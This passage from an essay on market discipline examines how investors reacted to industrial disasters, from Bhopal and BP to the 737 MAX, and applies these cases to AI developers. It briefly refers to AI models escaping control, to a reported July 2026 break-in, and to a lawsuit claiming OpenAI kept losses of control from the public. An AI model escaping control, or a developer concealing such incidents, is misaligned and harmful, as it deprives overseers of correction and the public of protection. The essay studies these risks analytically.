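Bui also found a statistical flaw in the earlier event studies. Most event studies cover events on many different dates, so researchers can treat each company's unexplained price movement as independent of the others. But the Toxics Release Inventory came out on the same day for every company, so any other news affecting polluting industries that day would have moved many of their share prices together.

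Even a weak correlation between companies' share prices can make a market reaction much harder to detect. Suppose 400 companies' shares each typically move 2% a day for unexplained reasons. If the movements are independent, the average across all 400 will typically move only 0.1% by chance, so an average fall of 0.3% would be strong evidence of a reaction. With a correlation of just 0.05 between any two companies, the typical chance movement rises to about 0.46%, and the same fall could easily be chance. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant reaction among oil companies. The correction makes the 1989 result less certain, though it does not show that investors in other industries ignored the figures.

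State regulation could also explain what Konar and Cohen found. If investors expected state governments to crack down on the worst polluters, those companies' shares would fall most. The same companies would later make the largest cuts because the states forced them to, even if their managers ignored the share price. Bui thinks that state and local governments' use of the data is the most likely way that publishing it reduced emissions.

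Some of the improvement was also smaller than it seemed. Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998), in *Toxics Release Information*, studied chemical companies, whose shares fell when the agency published new figures each year from 1990 to 1994. Companies that lost value later released less waste at their own sites but sent more elsewhere, and the total they produced hardly changed. Investors' pressure seems to have affected where the waste went more than how much companies produced, though sending waste away can be an improvement if a specialist treats it safely.

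Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, warns that a company can use a similar trick to improve its ranking, turning a dirty subsidiary into an outside supplier. He adds that securities analysts had little use for the disclosures in the form the government published them, but corporate environmental managers told him they watched their competitors' figures to see who was ahead. Pollution also fell more in states where more people belonged to environmental groups.

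Newspapers may also have made companies more careful. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions. In Campa's model, a company cuts emissions before any story appears because it fears losing customers if one does. That would be a kind of market discipline, but it would come from customers and would not show up as a fall in the share price.

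Lawsuits have produced changes that are easier to trace. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* found that after a company was sued over pollution, chemical releases by other companies in the same narrow industry fell by 12.7% compared with those of companies in related industries. These other companies had not been sued themselves, so they were probably reacting to the risk of being sued next.

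### Airline crashes

Airline customers have a much better reason to care about safety than a chemical company's customers, because they are on the plane when it crashes, and investors know this. *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, reviews research on 138 disasters involving listed American carriers between 1962 and 2003. The airline's shares fell by an average of 2.8% within one trading day of the news, and the aircraft manufacturer's fell by 0.8%.

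Investors also react differently to a crash depending on who is at fault. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney reported in 1989 that an airline's shares fell after crashes blamed on the airline but not after other crashes. Krieger and Chen (2015), in *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault*, found that manufacturers' shares typically fell by about 0.5% after an accident, and that the reaction differed greatly depending on whether the manufacturer might be at fault. If shares fell by the same amount after every crash, regardless of fault, airlines would have less incentive to be careful.

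Some of this pressure does not depend on the government. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) estimated that a fatal crash cost the manufacturer's shareholders $21.3 million on average when the aircraft's structural soundness was in question. Regulation and lawsuits could not account for all of the loss. Unlike passengers, airlines employ engineers who can judge an aircraft, and they can order a different one if they have doubts about it.

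Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that an airline's value fell by a statistically significant amount after a crash, but that the fall was only a small part of what the accident cost society. Insurance covers most of the direct costs. Airlines cannot insure against losing passengers, but passengers soon come back, and the loss is equivalent to about 10–15% of one month's traffic.

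By a rough calculation, shareholders lose much less from a plane crash than passengers do. Suppose an airline worth $10 billion has a crash that kills 150 people, and its shares fall 2.8%. The shareholders lose $280 million. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, the deaths alone are a loss of $1.5 billion. A safety measure that cut the yearly chance of such a crash from 2% to 1% would save the shareholders an average of $2.8 million a year and the passengers $15 million.

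Compensation closes little of this gap. Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025) puts payments to victims' families at $2.4 million to $4.1 million per passenger, or $360 million to $615 million for 150 people. Insurers pay most of that, and premiums have traditionally depended more on the whole industry's record than on each airline's. The American Airlines jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington, so investors may also have doubted that the airline was to blame.

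It is hard to find an airline that became safer because its share price fell. Scheraga and Ornstein argue in *Market forces and airline safety* that price movements after crashes are large but give airlines no direct motive to improve safety, because they reflect the use of airline shares as short-term investments. Akyildirim and colleagues studied 610 incidents between 1995 and 2019 and found that the extra volatility in share prices disappeared within sixty days. Managers who expect the volatility to pass that quickly have less reason to change how their company maintains its planes.

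Incidents and deaths in flying both declined over those years. Throughout, airlines had to follow detailed rules on maintenance and training, and government investigators published the causes of crashes so that other airlines could correct the same fault. These investigations also help investors, who could not keep telling which airlines were at fault for their crashes without them.

### Banks' bondholders and depositors

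Banks give investors a more direct motive. A subordinated debenture is a bond that a failed bank repays only after it has repaid its depositors and most other lenders. Its holders lose money early in a failure, so they should be among the first to object to danger. They can demand a higher yield, roughly equal to:

extra yield = chance of failure × share of the money lost × chance that the government does not rescue bondholders

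Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing each year, and its bondholders would lose 60% of their money if it failed. If they expected no rescue, they would want an extra 1.2% a year in interest, or $12 million on $1 billion of bonds. If they thought the government would rescue them nine times out of ten, they would want only an extra 0.12%, or $1.2 million. Halving its chance of failure would save the bank $6 million a year in the first case, but only $0.6 million in the second.

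In 1984 the US government rescued Continental Illinois, a large bank, and its bondholders lost nothing. Bond yields at the time had little to do with how risky individual banks were. Later in the decade the government became less willing to absorb investors' losses. Flannery and Sorescu (1996), in *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, studied yields from 1983 to 1991 and concluded that investors had responded rationally to these changes in policy. Investors demanded higher yields from riskier banks when they stood to lose money themselves.

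Martinez Peria and Schmukler (2001), in *Do Depositors Punish Banks for Bad Behavior?*, found that depositors in Argentina, Chile and Mexico in the 1980s and 1990s both withdrew money from risky banks and demanded higher interest from them. The working paper version reports that even small, insured depositors withdrew their money, perhaps because they doubted that the insurance would pay in full or on time.

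A bank must find the cash to meet a withdrawal whether or not its managers care about investors' opinions. But when a shareholder is unhappy with an AI developer, they can only sell their shares to someone else, and the developer keeps the money it raised. The nearest equivalent to a withdrawal would be a lender refusing to renew the developer's loan, or an investor refusing to fund its next data center.

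The evidence on whether managers then took less risk is mixed. Bliss and Flannery, using data from 1986 onward, could not show that investors had any useful influence on American banks. Baele and colleagues did find that managers adjusted their strategy after their bank's shares became much more volatile than those of the best-performing similar banks.

In *The Disciplinary Effect of Subordinated Debt on Bank Risk Taking*, Nguyen studied listed banks around the world from 2002 to 2008 and found that subordinated debt reduced risk-taking. The results suggest that it did so only where bank regulation and economic development were above a certain level, so bondholders seem to have added to reasonably good regulation rather than made up for poor regulation.

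Belkhir's *Do subordinated debt holders discipline bank risk-taking?* uses about 500,000 quarterly observations of American banks from 1995 to 2009. Banks managed their risks as their bondholders would have wished only when the bondholder was the bank's own parent company, which can give orders, see internal reports and replace the managers. Outside bondholders, who were supposed to supply the market discipline, had no such measurable effect.

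Kwan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compared listed and unlisted banking companies and found that the listed ones tended to take more risk. The comparison of shares to options would predict this result. Double liability, by contrast, led bankers to take less risk.

Investors also know less than a good inspector. DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (2001), in *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices*, found that government examinations of large banks uncovered information relevant to bondholders that bond prices did not immediately reflect. Bank examiners can demand to see the loan files, whereas outsiders judging an AI developer's safety have mostly had to rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

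### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but the owner, General Public Utilities, lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months. The cleanup cost about $1 billion and took until 1993. The company stopped paying dividends and came close to bankruptcy.

Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis found in 1983 that shares in electricity companies other than the plant's owner also did worse than usual after the Three Mile Island accident, and that companies relying on nuclear power lost more. Their plants were no less safe than before, but investors had learned that reactors of this kind could have expensive accidents, and they expected the government to order costly changes at all of them.

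Each utility therefore had a reason to want the others to run their reactors carefully. By the end of that year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers to inspect and grade each plant. The grades go to the chief executives of the other nuclear companies, who know that the next accident could cost them billions. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

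American reactors became more reliable, with automatic shutdowns falling from an average of about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The share-price losses may have contributed by helping to persuade chief executives to pay for inspections and accept criticism from competitors. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also rewriting its rules, tightening operator training and ordering new equipment, and no study separates the two effects cleanly.

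The institute depended on the regulator because it could embarrass a chief executive but could not close a plant. In 1987 the regulator shut down Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had been complaining about the plant for years, but the company's leaders did not leave until after the shutdown.

Like nuclear utilities, AI developers have an interest in one another's conduct, but they lack an inspectorate with as much access as the nuclear industry's. The independent evaluators that Dario Amodei proposed would be a step towards one. However, a utility that slowed down to fix its reactor did not risk losing its local customers to a faster rival, as an AI developer might.

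### Bhopal

Union Carbide, an American chemical company, owned just over half of the Indian company that owned the Bhopal plant. After the leak there in December 1984, Union Carbide's shares lost more than a quarter of their value within weeks. A 1994 study by Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten found that the shares of 47 other chemical companies also fell. They fell less for companies that had previously told investors more about their environmental risks, perhaps because investors thought those companies were better prepared for new rules.

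Union Carbide paid much less than investors had feared. An American court sent the Bhopal victims' claims to India. The Indian government sought more than $3 billion but settled for $470 million in 1989, and Union Carbide's shares rose on the news.

The fall in the share price changed the company a great deal, but the changes had little to do with safety. In 1985 GAF, a smaller chemical company, tried to buy Union Carbide while it was cheap. Union Carbide defended itself by borrowing heavily to buy back its own shares, and sold its consumer brands to help pay the debt. The takeover threat, which is supposed to discipline managers, left a hazardous company with more debt and less money to spare. In August 1985, eight months after Bhopal, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent about 135 people for medical treatment.

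The American chemical industry adopted a safety code, Responsible Care, in 1988. It had no independent inspectors at first and no real penalties. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Chemical companies, like nuclear utilities, had seen their shares fall because of someone else's accident, but they went a long time without a system like the nuclear industry's for finding out which companies were careless.

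Bhopal was exceptional, but chemical plants explode often enough for researchers to compare accidents. Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Marie-Aude Laguna examined 64 explosions between 1990 and 2005 and found that the companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value over two days. Each death was associated with a loss of $164 million, far above the value usually placed on a life. The deadliest explosions also tend to destroy the most equipment and stop production for longest, so the $164 million does not measure how much investors penalized a company for a death alone.

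*Unexpected Media Coverage and Stock Market Returns* (Laguna, 2009) found that heavy news coverage of a disaster made the company's share price fall less, with pollution, deaths and the company's characteristics held equal. The paper compared disasters that received more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their severity, such as how much other news there was that day. Early reports may reassure investors who would otherwise imagine something worse.

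### BP after Deepwater Horizon

BP suffered one of the largest losses investors have ever imposed on a company for an accident. The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting an oil spill that lasted 87 days. Within about ten weeks, BP's shares had lost more than half their value, or roughly $100 billion. The company eventually put its costs at about $65 billion, so at the lowest point investors must have feared something worse, such as bankruptcy or exclusion from American waters.

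Most of what the Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP was liability for harm it had caused, and BP could pay it. American law at the time capped a company's liability for damages from an offshore oil spill at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or broken safety rules, but BP gave up that protection under political pressure and set aside $20 billion for claims. It suspended its dividend and sold large parts of the business. A small exploration company could not have paid nearly as much.

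BP also changed its conduct. It replaced its chief executive, created a safety division with the power to intervene in operations, and based bonuses for the last quarter of 2010 entirely on safety. By BP's own count, its most serious leaks and similar accidents fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. Part of that drop came from selling operations, including a refinery in Texas City, and the risks of those operations passed to the new owners.

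The same refinery is a reason for caution about the rest of this history, because BP did not learn enough from an ordinary disaster there to prevent an extraordinary one elsewhere. An explosion at the refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and BP paid compensation and fines and received bad publicity. The chief executive who took over in 2007 promised to concentrate on safety. Three years later, the company had a worse accident in a different part of the business.

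Other oil companies, including ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell, also prepared for a blowout. These four set up a company to build a $1 billion system for capping a damaged well. Like the shutdown system in the earlier AI example, it reduces the damage from an accident but not the chance of one. However, oil companies had two reasons to pay for it. The largest could survive a spill and would save money if it ended sooner. The government also would not grant new deepwater permits until companies showed that they could contain a spill.

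### What investors add to regulation

In nearly all of these cases, investors were partly forecasting what courts and governments would do. Cohen reviewed research on oil spills, chemical spills and prosecutions, and found little evidence that companies lost anything beyond fines, cleanup bills and similar costs. If a company's shares lose $100 million in value after a spill, and the fines and cleanup come to $95 million, only the other $5 million could reflect customers' disgust or investors' distrust of the managers. Nearly all of the fall would disappear if the government stopped enforcing the law.

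Investors' forecasts can still be useful. BP's shares lost half their value years before its final settlement with the government, so its managers felt the loss while still deciding how to run the company. Investors can also react to a danger before a slow regulator has proved anything, as they did with the makers of suspect aircraft. They may also punish companies that the regulator has not yet acted against, as they did after Three Mile Island.

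Where governments are weak, however, investors have less government action to forecast. Cohen compares disclosure to a pollution tax, which doesn't guarantee a particular level of emissions the way permits that cap the total do. A company will cut its pollution if doing so costs less than the trouble it expects from not cutting. Disclosure might therefore achieve nothing, and Cohen doubts that it can replace regulation. If disclosure fails to curb ordinary pollution, more people become ill and governments have a reason to try something stricter, but after a catastrophe there may be no chance to adjust.

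### Conditions for effective discipline

The successes, and the partial successes, have several things in common.

- The harm recurs or shows early. Factories reported their emissions every year, which let investors compare a company with its rivals and with its own past. A bank's bad loans usually appear in its accounts before it fails. AI developers could publish comparable figures on how often their models escape control, but a danger that first appears with a much more capable model would have no record to compare.
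- Investors can tell who is responsible. Airlines lost value after crashes blamed on them, partly because someone was able to examine the evidence. That is harder with AI, because few outsiders can inspect the model.
- The company can pay, and nobody will rescue it. BP had enough money for its shareholders to feel another billion dollars of damage. Bondholders charged for risk once they thought they might lose their own money.
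- Someone with power acts on the news. Depositors took out their cash, passengers briefly flew with someone else, a parent company gave its bank instructions and regulators threatened to close plants. Shareholders who merely sold had much less effect.

A company can meet these conditions only partly, or meet some without the others. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance*, a 2013 study, found that investors' reactions to toxic emissions differed between three heavily polluting industries, although all three published the same kind of data.

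The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 met more of the conditions than most AI dangers would. It was visible, the culprit was clear, and the damage was small enough to pay for. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, although it had no share price to protect. California's lawsuit also brings in a party with the power to act.

Early warnings help only if they reach someone who will respond. In December 1981, a worker at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal died after a leak of phosgene, a poisonous gas. The company's engineers listed serious hazards at the plant in 1982, and a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, published articles that year predicting a disaster. These warnings were specific and correct, but few investors in New York would have seen them, and managers did not do enough about them in the two and a half years before the disaster.

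## When have investors rewarded dangerous conduct?

In May 1984, executives at the chemical company DuPont met to discuss perfluorooctanoic acid, or PFOA, which had turned up in tap water near one of their plants in West Virginia. The plant used PFOA to make the non-stick coating Teflon. DuPont's scientists already knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. The company had monitored seven babies whose mothers worked with PFOA, found that two had birth defects, and then moved women out of the unit.

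The executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favored stopping, but the executives chose to carry on as before, and the company more than doubled production. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents from later lawsuits to examine whether this was the best choice for shareholders, and concludes that it may very well have been.

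### DuPont's calculation

An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total in 1984 dollars. Giving up PFOA would have put profits worth about $1.1 billion at risk. Shapira and Zingales estimated the harm at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people with the highest exposure. Burning the waste was therefore the best choice for society, because it would have kept the profits and prevented much of the harm for about a twentieth of the harm's cost.

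DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion in penalties and settlements, most of it decades after 1984. Interest rates were high in 1984, so the delay greatly reduced the value of those payments at that time. The last column of the table uses Shapira and Zingales's discount rate of 9.8%.

| Year | What DuPont paid for | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | Under $0.1 million |
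| 2005 | Settlement with residents over drinking water | $107 million | $15 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | About $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | Federal penalty for withholding information | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 injury claims | $671 million | $31 million |

The payments come to about $100 million in 1984 money. A company that cares only about its shareholders will install the incinerator if:

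chance of getting caught × penalties > cost of the incinerator

With penalties of $100 million and a cost of $18.8 million to prevent the pollution, polluting was cheaper for DuPont if the chance of getting caught was below 19%. Even if DuPont had been certain of getting caught, the penalties would not have justified giving up PFOA, because they came to less than a tenth of the profits from it.

No document shows how likely the executives thought DuPont was to be caught. Shapira and Zingales argue that their estimate was probably below 19%, because DuPont was caught only after several unlikely events. A farmer whose cattle were dying found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's staff wrote candid emails without realizing that opponents could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical checks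 before they fell ill. The residents' lawyers then spent settlement money on a huge health study. If each event had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all four would be only about 6%.

Someone else might have exposed DuPont in another way, which weakens that argument. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks late. The companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Executives in 1984 therefore had good reason to think that companies usually got away with not reporting risks.

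### Why lawsuits and reputation did not deter DuPont

Investors could not have priced the danger in 1984 because DuPont kept it secret. They saw a profitable product and a company with an excellent environmental reputation. Outsiders began to learn about PFOA only in the early 2000s.

DuPont worked to delay paying for its PFOA pollution. A company lawyer taught employees what not to write down about the chemical. When scientists asked for money to study its effects in 1991, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales doubt that larger penalties would solve the problem, because a company that expects a larger penalty has more reason to hide the evidence. They put more weight on making companies pay sooner. If DuPont had paid ten years earlier, the penalties would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance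 of getting caught was below 7.4%.

The delay also protected the executives' reputations. By 2003, when serious press coverage began, 19 of the 29 people who had served as directors in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no press reports that linked the other ten to PFOA. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, later chaired the boards of Bank of America and Shell, which both praised his commitment to sustainability. In 2015 DuPont moved the business that had used PFOA into a separate company, Chemours, and referred reporters' questions to it.

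The plant's neighbors were harmed first. By 2012, doctors had diagnosed 3,500 of them with diseases that an independent panel linked to PFOA, though some would have fallen ill anyway. Shareholders paid later, and many of them had probably not owned the shares in 1984. The punishment changed DuPont's conduct slowly. When its supplier, 3M, stopped making PFOA in the early 2000s, DuPont began making its own. It gave up the chemical in 2013 and replaced it with a related one whose long-term effects are still uncertain.

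DuPont had the money to pay for the harm, but people outside the company did not see it early. An AI developer could hide a near miss more easily than a catastrophe. According to California's complaint, OpenAI kept most of its losses of control from the public. Some AI harms could also take years to appear. A thief who copied a model could use it long afterwards, and the developer could not recall it.

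AI companies may find it harder to keep secrets, however. One DuPont employee, who had a family to support in a town with few comparable employers, kept quiet for fear of losing the job. AI researchers can find other work more easily, and several have criticized their companies in public.

### Banks before 2008

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) found that banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better in the 2008 financial crisis. There was some evidence that they did worse, in both share returns and profits relative to shareholders' capital. Paying executives in share options made no difference. The paper gives no support to the common view that bank executives caused the crisis by gambling with their shareholders' money. If that view were right, chief executives with more of their own wealth in bank shares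 should have run safer banks.

The chief executives did not sell their shares before the crash, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence of hedging against a fall. The executives lost enormous sums as a result, so they probably did not know the crash was coming.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) set out the opposing view, that pay schemes led executives to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. One reason to take this view seriously is how much money executives had already taken out. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed, had received about $1.4 billion and $1 billion respectively from bonuses and share sales since 2000. They could lose a fortune in the crash and still be rich. This explains why executives might have been careless with their remaining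 shares, but not why banks whose executives' interests were better aligned with shareholders' did no better than others.

Research on boards supports the same conclusion. In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz (2012) describe a comparison of large banks around the world from July 2007 to December 2008. Their article, *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), reports that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards performed significantly worse than others and had been no less risky beforehand. Stulz (2012) adds that these banks were closer to default in 2006. The comparison explains differences in performance between banks, not the cause of the crisis.

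A shareholder-friendly board makes managers do what shareholders want, and shareholders may want risk. Suppose a bank earns 1% a year on its assets after paying its lenders. If it has $10 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money, shareholders earn 10%. If it has $30, as Lehman roughly did, they earn 30%, so the riskier bank looks better managed in a good year, but a 4% fall in the value of its assets leaves shareholders with nothing. Banks that investors favored in 2006 did especially badly in the financial crisis.

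Shareholders and managers also both misjudged the danger. Stulz observes that banks in countries with tighter limits on their activities did better because they could not make some investments that went wrong, though nobody had expected them to. Even bankers who were uneasy faced pressure to keep up with rivals. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, said that while the music was playing, you had to get up and dance.

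Shareholders lost heavily, but the recession also badly hurt people who had never owned bank shares, and US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. The US Treasury put about $245 billion into banks and eventually got back more than that, so the recession cost the public far more than the bank rescues did.

Lenders had little reason to restrain the largest banks because they did not expect to lose their own money. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped another bank take over Bear Stearns, and Bear's lenders escaped losses. In September the government let Lehman fail, and the next day it rescued the insurer AIG. Because lenders expected rescues, the largest banks could borrow cheaply whatever they did with the money. Shareholders kept the extra profit in good years, so they had a reason to want risk even at banks whose failure would wipe them out.

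A founder's large shareholding is weak protection against dangerous conduct by an AI developer. It gives the founder a strong reason to avoid ruin, but it does not help if the founder underestimates the danger or thinks the risk is worth taking. Unlike the bankers, several AI executives have publicly said that their products could cause a catastrophe. If one happened, ignorance would be a poor explanation, but competitive pressure would be as good an explanation as it was for Citigroup.

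### Boeing's 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an airliner that competed with Boeing's 737 and promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency from its new engines. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that the company would probably design a new plane instead of putting new engines on the 737. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By August 2011 Boeing had decided to give the 737 new engines. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

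The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes what followed in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by itself. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing did not tell pilots about it. One aim of the program was to spare airlines the expense of simulator training. In an internal test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

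A false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and all 189 people on board died. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 157.

According to research the committee cites, Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019 and paid $17.4 billion in dividends. Together, that was enough to develop six new airliners. Boeing could therefore have afforded more testing, but it might not have done more even if it had kept the money. A new design would have taken years longer, and Boeing stood to lose customers to Airbus in the meantime. The pressure to match Airbus probably mattered more than the payments to shareholders.

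Managers passed that pressure on to their staff. Representative Rick Larsen said they had put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* disputes the committee's finding of tremendous financial pressure from Airbus and criticizes the report for relying on newspaper articles. The committee's Democratic staff did write the report without their Republican colleagues. But without competitive pressure, it is hard to explain why Boeing changed its plans within months of Airbus's launch, after a large customer threatened to leave.

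Investors rewarded Boeing even after the first crash. Its shares traded at $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash and $440 nine days before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, a 15% rise while the S&P 500 fell slightly. Some observers had blamed Lion Air's pilots and maintenance. In December 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that unless Boeing fixed the MCAS software, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. Investors did not see that estimate, and the FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

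After the second crash, regulators worldwide grounded the plane, and Boeing lost about a tenth of its market value within a week. By early 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at about $19 billion. Levin (2020) also puts Boeing's losses in the billions in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*. The shares fell to $133 by May 2020, mostly because the pandemic had stopped people flying. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. This included about $1.8 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families, and a criminal fine of $244 million, which was 0.4% of what Boeing had paid out to shareholders between 2013 and 2019.

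Boeing dismissed its chief executive, recommended simulator training and corrected the particular fault by redesigning MCAS to use two sensors. It was slower to improve its factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts, and investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training and supervision. The FAA then limited how many of the planes Boeing could build each month, which hurt the company more directly than the fine had.

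Boeing's investors lacked an independent inspector who could tell them early who was responsible. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees certify much of the plane on its behalf. Airlines could not easily punish Boeing either, because Airbus was the only other large supplier and had a long waiting list.

An AI developer has more rivals than Boeing, so its customers could leave sooner. But outsiders have less power to inspect an AI model than the FAA had to inspect an airliner, and most models need no certificate before they go on sale. Boeing's investors also understood the first crash only after the second, and an AI catastrophe might not be preceded by a smaller accident with the same cause.

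### Would a government rescue an AI company?

Boeing also shows how the prospect of government help can benefit a company that never receives a direct bailout. In March 2020 Congress set aside $17 billion for businesses critical to national security, which many people took to mean Boeing. The Federal Reserve promised to support the corporate bond market. Weeks later, Boeing raised $25 billion from private lenders and said it would not need the government's money.

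Democratic senator Adam Schiff warned in *No AI company is too big to fail* (November 2026) that AI companies and their investors may be assuming a rescue like those of 2008. He points to the industry's opaque borrowing and falling free cash flow, and wants Congress to rule out a rescue. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances. Both are worried about a financial collapse rather than an accident, but lenders who expect a rescue after a collapse might reasonably expect one after an accident too.

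That expectation can make a company less careful even if its shareholders would lose everything. Lenders who expect a rescue charge little extra for risk, as bank bondholders did in the early 1980s. Suppose a developer has borrowed $100 billion, has a 3% chance of failing each year, and would repay only half if it failed. A new plan would add $1 billion a year to its expected profits but double its chance of failing. Without any hope of rescue, lenders would charge an extra $1.5 billion a year, so the plan would lose money. If they thought a rescue was 80% likely, they would charge only $0.3 billion extra, and shareholders would gain $0.7 billion a year.

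The calculation assumes that lenders notice the danger and can change their terms. It matters most for companies that borrow heavily, such as data center builders, and least for a developer financed mainly by selling shares.

The idea of a rescue has come up inside the industry too. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from The People United, cites a remark by OpenAI's finance chief about a federal "backstop" for the company's data-center debt. The executive withdrew the remark soon after making it in November 2025, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers. The letter also says that OpenAI has offered the government a multibillion-dollar stake in the company and that President Trump likes the idea of owning parts of AI companies.

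Owning a stake in an AI developer would give the government a reason to protect the developer's share price. If the government owned 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that lowered the company's value by 5% would cost the Treasury $5 billion. Kyrylenko (2026) objects to such stakes for a different reason, arguing in the conservative magazine article *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that they would concentrate more power in Washington.

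Promises never to rescue a company are hard to believe, because the politicians who make them may have left office by the time one fails, and whoever is in office may find that letting it fail is worse than rescuing it. How much worse depends on what else would fail with it. A government could let an AI developer go bankrupt if customers could switch to a rival's model within days. Doing so would be much harder if hospitals, banks and the army all depended on the same model, or if the developer's debts would bring down its lenders.

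A government can also keep a business running without protecting its investors. When the United States rescued General Motors in 2009, a new company took over the factories. The old shareholders received nothing, and bondholders with claims of about $27 billion received 10% of the new company's shares and the right to buy more. A court could transfer a failed developer's models and computers to a new owner in the same way. If investors expected that treatment, the prospect of a rescue would encourage much less risk-taking.

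## Could shareholders make AI companies more cautious if they wanted to?

A diversified owner, such as an index fund, loses money when one of its companies harms the others. Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, argues that such an owner should make individual companies do less harm, even if they earn less. The owner gains whenever its share of a company's lost profit is smaller than its share of the benefit to its other holdings.

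Condon's example is climate change. If BlackRock, the world's largest investment manager, forced Chevron and Exxon to cut their emissions by 40%, and their shares fell by 20%, BlackRock's holdings in the two companies would lose $6.3 billion. Using a standard climate model, Condon estimated that the cut would spare BlackRock's whole portfolio $9.7 billion of damage. Condon calls this an oversimplification, because it leaves out how oil supply and demand would respond.

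### A fund that owns 7% of everything

In the earlier example, a developer worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $20 trillion disaster. Better security would halve that chance, and a shutdown system would cut the damage by four-fifths. Each measure would cost $5 billion a year. Suppose half of the damage, $10 trillion, would fall on other listed companies, which are together worth $70 trillion. The table shows what two funds would pay and save each year.

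| What the fund owns | Its part of the cost of either precaution | Saving from better security | Saving from the shutdown system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% of the developer only | $350 million | $35 million | Nothing |
| 7% of the developer and 7% of everything else | $350 million | $385 million | $560 million |

The diversified fund should want both precautions. So should a fund that owns 0.1% of everything, because its costs and savings shrink in the same proportion. But the smaller fund would have less reason to campaign for them, since it would pay for the whole campaign and receive 0.1% of the benefit.

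Even the larger fund's losses don't include harm to people, governments and unlisted businesses. An epidemic that mostly killed retired people in poor countries, for example, might not hurt the portfolio much. If other listed companies bore only a quarter of the damage, better security would save the fund $210 million a year and the shutdown system would save it $280 million, so neither would be worth $350 million to it.

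### Why fund managers might not act

In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Tallarita (2023) makes a similar objection about climate change. Index funds put most of their money in companies that do business in rich countries. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but provide only 8% of the revenue of the companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds.

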